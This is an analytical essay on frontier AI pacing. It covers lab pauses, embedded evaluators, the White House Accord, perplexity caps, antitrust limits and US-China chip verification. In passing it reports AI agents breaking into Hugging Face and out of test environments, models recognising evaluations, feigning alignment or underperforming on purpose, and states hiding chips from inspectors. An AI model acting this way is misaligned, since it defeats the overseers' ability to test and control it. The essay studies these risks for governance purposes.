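The follower catches up even sooner if it has about as much computing power as the leader. In the full model, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months if it has the same computing power as the leader and learns nothing from the leader. It makes the same progress faster than the leader did because it now has more chips than the leader had six months earlier.

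A company can survive being overtaken as long as nobody has gained a decisive advantage. The lead has changed many times, and the companies that lost it are still in business. A company that slows down today would lose mostly revenue, staff and influence.

One developer's restraint also does less for safety if several rivals keep racing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies the same model of danger to three companies. Each gets all the benefit of its own speed in the contest for customers but bears only part of the danger it creates. Racing takes them through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of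 the benefit.

Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to leave the pace of the race unchanged, because it sets no limit on speed. Six AI and chip companies signed the accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, in September 2026. Even under a common rule, American companies could still lose their lead to a foreign rival. In Gan's model of two countries, a leader moving at the pace the three companies would keep under their common rule falls behind after about 13.6 months.

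### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Companies' own policies reflect the fear of being overtaken. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to have in place as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already had a milder clause, which allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

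Anthropic's clause makes sense for a company that reasons like Gan's leader, since only a developer with a lead has time to slow down. But if every company adopted the same clause while the top two were a week apart, none of them would have to pause. Each company would also judge for itself whether its lead was significant, without knowing what models its rivals were keeping in-house.

According to Tech Trenches, an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop, regardless of what competitors did, if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise depends on Anthropic changing its mind, and thezvi sees no explanation of why the company would notice in time that it was wrong.

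### Mythos and the OpenAI pauses

Anthropic's longest known act of restraint was holding back Mythos, a finished model, for about four months from February 2026. In April it said it was doing so because the model was too dangerous for the public. Outsiders have known since then that Mythos existed and that Anthropic was restricting its sale, but for February and March we have only the company's word. In Epoch AI's results up to mid-June, OpenAI's best public model was slightly ahead of Anthropic's. That fits Amodei's claim that the delay hurt the company, but it doesn't show how far ahead Anthropic had been in February.

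Holding back a release does not stop research, since a company can keep using the model internally. It protects the public only if nobody else gains access to the model. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, it paused training of its most capable models for less than two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

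On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Its rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

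These pauses are weaker evidence than they seem that a company will give up a lead for the sake of safety. A company that sells a model that breaks out of its test environment may face lawsuits and angry customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to repair its systems even if it had no rivals and no concern about catastrophe. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up sales of a model it had already paid to develop. Shelving a model is also easier to confirm than pausing training, because customers can see whether a model is on sale but not whether a training run has stopped.

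### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. WPXI reports that no particular incident or concern caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

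Anthropic is using the delay to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to improve alignment, or getting a model to behave as people intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. In Gan's terms, this work adds to safety knowledge and reduces diffusion, so some of it may lengthen the lead that the delay uses up.

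Smaller research projects continue during the delay and will recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledges in notes cited by UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but it had released updates to Fable and Mythos three weeks before the announcement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays".

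The best outside evidence for the delay is Anthropic's S-1, which it filed with American regulators on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In passages quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It listed this as a business risk and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A false statement in an S-1 can bring legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The filing also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei's essay. But nobody outside the company can check the original November date or see when pretraining begins.

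Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, and Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait longer. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

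Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day wait is far too short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models follow once AI starts to build its own successors. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and even this overstates the delay, because Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

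The waiting period resembles the rule about older models that backfired in Gan's simulation. We can't infer much from the simulation about a two-week wait, because the lag in Gan's rule is months long. But if Anthropic greatly extended the wait and its rivals did not, it would slow down most when its models were most useful for research, which would give rivals their best chance to catch up at a dangerous moment.

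Outsiders probably can't confirm that Anthropic keeps to the rule. The company decides which projects count as safety work, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful, for example by finding a better way to train it to follow instructions. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone who checks the 14 days or any published record of which jobs used the new model.

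### Affordable or merely cheap

Events in 2026 give some support to the view that a leading company can hold back without much harm to its business. Anthropic kept Mythos off the market for months and was still about level with OpenAI in June. It disclosed the pretraining delay in its S-1 before investors put $81 billion into its shares. The share price then rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so we can't tell how much the announcement contributed.

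Six weeks may also be a larger sacrifice than it sounds. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled in a year, as METR estimates, the progress lost in six weeks would have taken about 12 weeks a year earlier. By Gan's simple formula, a company that halted completely for six weeks would lose first place unless it was at least three to five weeks ahead, depending on how much its nearest rival learns from it. American companies only sometimes have such a lead.

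But Anthropic did not halt completely, and the same facts also fit the view that companies choose restraint that does them little harm. Anthropic set the length of its delay, decides what counts as sufficient progress and can continue smaller research during it. It also kept selling its existing models. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year or a seventeenth of two. OpenAI's training pauses were even shorter.

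Both companies say they cannot go much further alone. Amodei wants the law to bind every frontier company. In a statement published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked the industry to agree on safety guidelines, because a more cautious company would otherwise lose out to reckless ones. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise argues that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. A company would say this if it sincerely wanted to slow down and feared its rivals, but also if it wanted credit for caution without having to slow down.

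The second view fits most of the record better, with Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra as the main exceptions. In both cases a company held back a model it could have sold, for about four months in the case of Mythos. The other measures show that a frontier company can withstand a delay of a few weeks, but not that it would give up its whole lead, let alone fall behind, to make its systems safer.

A developer would find it harder to slow down alone near the capability threshold, where it could permanently lose first place by delaying six weeks. Under its February policy, Anthropic can continue if a competitor is close behind, which is also when it would lose the most by slowing down.

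## Checking restraint inside AI companies

A company that will not slow down alone might do so if it knew its rivals were slowing down too, but at present it has little way of finding out. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards.

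### What a competitor would need to know

Four facts would tell a company most of what it needs to know about a rival's restraint.

| Fact | Evidence | Who holds it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a training run starts | Job logs, power use, cloud bills | The company and whoever runs its data centres | The company can call the first weeks a test, or start late and use more chips |
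| How much computing power goes to capability research | Budgets, job logs sorted by purpose | The company; a cloud provider sees how much it uses but not why | The company sorts the jobs itself |
| Whether a new model helps build its successor | Access logs, records of who or what wrote each piece of code | The company | Staff can call the work safety research, or reuse the model's ideas without mentioning it |
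| Whether a model passed its safety tests | Risk reports, test results, findings of outside evaluators | The company, which publishes part of it | The company picks the tests, and the model may notice that it is being tested |

The start date is the easiest of these to confirm, but it is a poor measure of speed. If a company postpones a 12-week training run by six weeks and then uses twice as many chips, the run still finishes at about the original date.

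The share of computing power that goes to capability research is a more informative measure, but jobs with different purposes can look alike. A model that answers customers' questions puts much the same load on the chips as a model that writes practice problems for training its successor. The same amount of computing also produces more progress as methods improve, so a company that halved its research computing while its methods became twice as efficient would not have slowed down. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from such efficiency gains.

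Outsiders can hardly tell whether a model is helping to build its successor. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that a data centre used for this looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

Companies publish more about safety tests than about the other three facts, but the tests are becoming less reliable. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he expects that future models will more often recognise when they are being evaluated, and that today's methods of checking alignment will work less well.

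The evidence also has to arrive quickly, because a company that halts with a one-week lead could lose first place within two weeks. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, published in June 2026, would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such reports can inform the public about a company's practices, but they come much too late for a rival that must decide this week whether to keep holding back.

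### How embedded evaluators work

Evaluators who work inside a company can see much of this evidence as it appears. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. The essay links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and shares its slogan.

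Anthropic announced its first such team on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators with this access can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices for training, deployment and safeguards. For example, they could look up when a training run began or ask the engineers who started it. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be able to tell when a test has failed to measure what it should, such as when a model only pretends to be aligned.

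METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, demand that METR remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. A rival can therefore read what METR publishes but has no right to ask METR questions.

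Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic bars its evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR relies mainly on donations, but Anthropic chose it and can presumably end the arrangement, which is voluntary. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, although a company that removed its evaluators after such a report would also alarm observers. Anthropic's June proposal would partly address this problem by creating a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, which is meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

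Anthropic withholds customers' data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models even from METR. It fears that the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but Clubic reports that the company tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. Not knowing the architecture makes it harder to judge how fast the company is advancing, because a better architecture is one way to get a more capable model from the same computing power. The exception for legal privilege is common in audits, but a company could abuse it to hide an embarrassing investigation by putting its lawyers in charge.

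METR also separates the team from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees. This should reduce leaks. If METR kept the same separation at a second company, though, nobody could compare the two companies' internal records.

Six evaluators may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get bigger teams, rotating staff and an examination process developed over decades. His objection is strongest if the evaluators are meant to vouch for the whole company. Six people with access to the job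 logs could probably confirm one narrow promise, such as Anthropic's 14-day rule.

### How far the companies had got by December

Anthropic had met much of its commitment within three months. METR was working inside the company, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is the kind of information a rival wants.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic was also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and was talking to Hugging Face.

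OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised in September to adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. METR and Redwood Research had already done a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. But Altman and Brockman's essay on shared safety standards, published at the end of November, doesn't mention embedded evaluators.

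Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about exposing trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access. At the end of November, thezvi concluded that the labs did good by letting evaluators in but had not given them the full employee-like access they had promised, because the labs had intellectual property to protect.

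### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends some outside checking to companies that had made no such promise. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main commitments. Each company is to:

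- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the voluntary agreement does not create a common auditor or require a single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

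On 3 December, the signatories met Trump's AI task force and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

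A company will soon be able to find out whether its rivals have hired auditors, but perhaps not what the auditors find. Under the Accord, the auditors report to the board committee, and the published commitments don't require anyone to release the reports. This resembles a financial audit, in which a company hires and pays its own auditor, who reports to a board committee. But investors can rely on financial audits to some extent because of safeguards that the Accord lacks: the law sets the accounting rules, regulators inspect the auditors, and executives who certify false accounts can go to prison.

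It also covers only one of the four facts, the state of a company's safety controls. An auditor would have no reason to report when the next training run starts or what share of the chips is used for capabilities work, so a company could comply fully and still race.

### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

Amodei wants legislation to go further than the Accord. His November essay sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

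Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The speed limit would make such a wait a legal requirement and lengthen it to 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend that period, according to Freedom Bunker. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would add up to 12 to 18 months if, as Häggström supposed, six more generations of models follow once AI starts to build its successors. That falls within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, though continued research with older models would again shorten the actual delay.

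An embedded evaluator could check much of this. The company's systems record who uses a model and when, so the evaluator could see whether capability researchers had used it before the period ended. The check would be simpler if the law allowed only a named safety team to use the model, because the evaluator would not have to judge the purpose of each experiment.

The start of the period is a weaker point, because companies save intermediate versions of a model throughout training and often keep training it after they start using it. A company could do its research with a version from the week before training officially ended. A workable law would have to restart the period for every version above a certain capability, or apply the ban once a model in training passed that level.

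Amodei's other proposal that would directly affect speed is a set of safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Public agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and could block their training or deployment. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, a company whose model can break into software by itself at a certain success rate must certify the model's alignment in specified ways before continuing.

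An outside tester can check the first half of that rule fairly easily by giving the model the same hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. The count may be too low if the company withholds its best tools or the model underperforms on purpose, but a high count is hard to dispute.

The second half is much harder, because there is no agreed test for alignment. A model that behaves well in every test may be aligned, or it may have recognised the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same weakness in OpenAI's June framework, which specifies how federal law should override state law in far more detail than how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who should assess the models. Most of what the system needs to work does not exist yet. A threshold that depends on an alignment test would in practice leave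 the decision to whoever interprets the results, so the choice of agency would matter more than the wording of the rule.

### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's Altman and Brockman propose that labs agree on a limit to how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and pass each capability threshold only after showing that sufficient safeguards are in place. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

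Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its perplexity is lower when it gives more probability, on average, to the token that actually comes next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the recent model about 47%.

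Pachocki argues that major new abilities have come from progress on this number, though nobody could predict which ability would appear at which score. He expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. He therefore wants labs to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

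A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on computing power because it also captures improvements in training efficiency. If a company finds a more efficient way to train, its models' perplexity falls even though its computing use stays the same, whether people or AI systems made the discovery.

Pachocki admits that labs would struggle to compare their scores because they use different training data and test their models on different text. Microsoft's head of AI also says that the scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. thezvi adds that labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one lab's model divides a document into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, for a total of 800. A second lab's model predicts the document equally well, so its total is also 800, but it divides the document into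 900 tokens and therefore scores 800/900, or 0.89. That difference of 0.09 is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Labs could solve this part of the problem by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot see, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no comparable figures are available from other labs. A neutral evaluator could keep a secret set of texts and run every lab's model on it. Even then, a company that wanted to stay under the limit could make its model look weaker by leaving out training data that resembled the test.

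A more serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Much recent progress has come from later training that teaches models to reason step by step, which does not lower perplexity. thezvi reads OpenAI's figures as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart. If labs had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025.

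For now, OpenAI's numbers are more useful as information than as a limit. They show that its pretraining sped up sharply in 2026, and OpenAI published them even though they help competitors see where it stands. But Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the company has not said who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rule. Of the autumn's proposals, evaluators could begin checking the waiting period soonest, since it depends mostly on records companies already keep.

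### Why an agreement could be illegal

US law may prevent companies from making such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. These include price fixing and agreements between competitors to restrict output.

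A promise between AI companies to slow down could count as a restriction of output. If a court saw it as nothing more than that, Holland & Knight expects that no safety justification would make it lawful. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected such a justification from a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that the society could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

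A court might be more lenient toward a narrower agreement. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement between companies to slow capability development with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it omits the promise to slow development, which is the part that would slow the race.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the legal risk of competitors agreeing to pause in June, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause. Verification can add to that risk if it requires competitors to show each other their training schedules and computing budgets, since cartels use such exchanges to enforce their agreements. An evaluator who told the others only whether a company had kept its promise would reveal much less. Anthropic could embed evaluators on its own without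 this risk, because doing so requires no agreement between competitors.

Existing exemptions offer only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and it limits the partners' liability for damages if they register the venture with the government. The Act suits a joint safety laboratory, but it generally does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, as a pacing agreement would.

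The Accord helps a little, because the companies can meet to discuss safety standards with the government's open support. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under it. But the president's signature does not suspend the Sherman Act. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to prop up petrol prices partly by arguing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Companies would need firmer protection to agree to limit how fast they develop AI, so Amodei has asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers.

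*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four ways to organise a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause under certain conditions, hire the same auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests, or pause because the law requires it. The second and third options are the most exposed to antitrust suits. A legal requirement avoids this problem because companies would not need to make agreements with their rivals, but Congress would have to pass it.

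### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

The companies asking for these rules also lead the market. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that only companies with large legal teams can afford such regulation, so the incumbents would write the rules and shut everyone else out. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually end up controlling their own regulation. Trump has asked when an industry's leaders ever sought rules that would bankrupt them.

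The objection fits some of the proposals better than others. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leaders most, because a start-up with a weaker model would not have to wait, and followers would have time to catch up. An auditing requirement would be harder on small companies, which pay almost as much for an audit as large ones do. A law could exempt companies below a certain level of capability or spending, but a newcomer would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. A private agreement among today's leaders would be the easiest for them to turn to their advantage, which is one reason to keep antitrust law in force until a public body is in charge.

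Amodei has also taken positions that do not suit an incumbent. According to thezvi, he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for the harm they cause. A company looking mainly for protection would more likely ask for a single lenient federal rule and immunity from lawsuits, though this doesn't prove that his motives are pure.

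Le Pogam's second objection is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could block it. An agency with the power to extend a waiting period could favour one company or act on a president's wishes. Published criteria and court appeals would limit this, but a company that won its appeal after six months might already have fallen behind its competitors.

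### What a company would lose if caught

A company that broke a voluntary promise today would mainly lose trust, and no authority could fine it for breaking the Accord. Its evaluators could publish their findings, some customers and staff might leave, and its rivals would have less reason to keep their own promises.

Laws against false statements apply more broadly, since investors can sue a listed company such as Anthropic if it misleads them about a delay that matters to its business. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, fines large developers up to $1 million per violation, including failures to follow the safety framework it requires them to publish. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore carry no penalty under SB 53.

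These sums are small for companies that raise tens of billions of dollars. An AI company could currently face a much larger penalty for agreeing with its rivals to slow down than for secretly breaking a promise to slow down. The Sherman Act allows fines of $100 million or more for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for obvious cartels. Private plaintiffs can also claim three times their losses.

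Anthropic's June proposal would add civil penalties for false statements, protect whistleblowers and let the government block risky models. Blocking a model would probably deter a company more than a fine, because it takes away the sales that made cheating attractive, however large they are. Blocking works less well if the company has cheated to automate its own research, because the model is valuable to the company even without customers. The authorities would then have to stop internal use too, and would again need someone inside the company to confirm that it had complied.

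## Checking restraint between countries

A government can order auditors into a domestic company, but it needs a rival government's consent to send them into a foreign data centre. It also has to expect more skilful cheating, because a state can help its companies hide their work and can punish staff who talk. Proposals for an agreement between the United States and China therefore rely on evidence that a determined state would struggle to fake, and most use evidence about computing power.

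### Why the proposals count chips

A developer needs algorithms, data and computing power to build a frontier model. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of the three to control because it requires physical chips, whereas anyone can copy algorithms and data onto a disk. A frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide from foreign governments.

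The number of chips a country has limits how much training it can do. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would need for runs of three sizes, if they worked at half that speed and lost no speed by being linked together. The two smaller sizes are thresholds in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the largest is about the size of the biggest runs of 2025.

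| H100 chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,600 | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks | 20 years |
| 5,000 | 1 hour | 5 days | 6 years |
| 1.5 million | 13 seconds | 22 minutes | 8 days |

Inspectors who know where all the large collections of chips are can therefore rule out a frontier training run anywhere else.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten verification methods into three groups: those a country can use alone, those that require access to the other country, and those that require an agreement about hardware. A country working alone can learn how many data centres its rival has and how much power they use, but it needs the rival's cooperation to learn much about what the chips inside are computing.

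### Declaring chips and confirming where they are

An agreement would begin with each country listing its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could also compare the list with manufacturers' sales records to look for missing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, MIRI, 2024) suggests that countries could start such inspections immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

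Chips could also report their location. Several servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This method reveals only the chip's general location and requires no visit. But the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that this method would need more secure chips.

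### Finding undeclared chips

A state that wanted to cheat would leave some chips off its list and probably start hiding them before the agreement took effect. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a large hidden site. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 1.5 million of them would use about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. If the state spread the chips over 100 sites, each site would use 21 megawatts and could pass for a factory. A group of 16 chips uses about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

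Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. Distributed training strengthens their case, because splitting a training run between several sites lets scattered chips do the work of a large data centre. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

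In its work on Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese agreement, the AI Futures Project estimated how much AI computing power a state could hide. According to a passage quoted below the LessWrong post *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that American intelligence would find the project. That many chips could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about eight days.

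Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, says that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. This makes the unaudited remainder sound smaller, because 1.4% of the world's computing power is a much larger share of China's. If China had a tenth of the world's total, for example, it would be hiding 14% of its own.

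A secret project also needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work are three of the six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, each a set of methods that could, if fully developed, verify compliance without the others. These three need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A state can improve its chances of avoiding detection by telling few people and choosing them carefully, but this limits the project's size.

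### Checking what the declared chips are doing

Inspectors who have counted the chips in a data centre still need to know whether those chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues' other three layers address this with devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, and security features built into the chips.

One approach is to account for all the computing a site could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares what it used them for, and inspectors confirm 97% of the total. At the speed assumed in the table, the other 3% could perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP a month, so the site could secretly exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within three months. A fleet of a million chips with the same 3% gap could do so in less than a day, so larger legal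 fleets need more precise accounts.

Inspectors can confirm a declared workload by repeating parts of it. During the work, the operator records what each chip did and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the records, so that the inspectors can detect any later changes. The inspectors then choose some records at random, run the same code on the same data and compare the results. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

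This catches false records but misses work that the operator never recorded, so inspectors also need an independent measure of how much the chips did, such as their power use. A state might also design code or data to pass the checks. Baker and colleagues list tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems. An honest operator can also fail the checks, because the same calculation on an AI chip doesn't always give exactly the same result.

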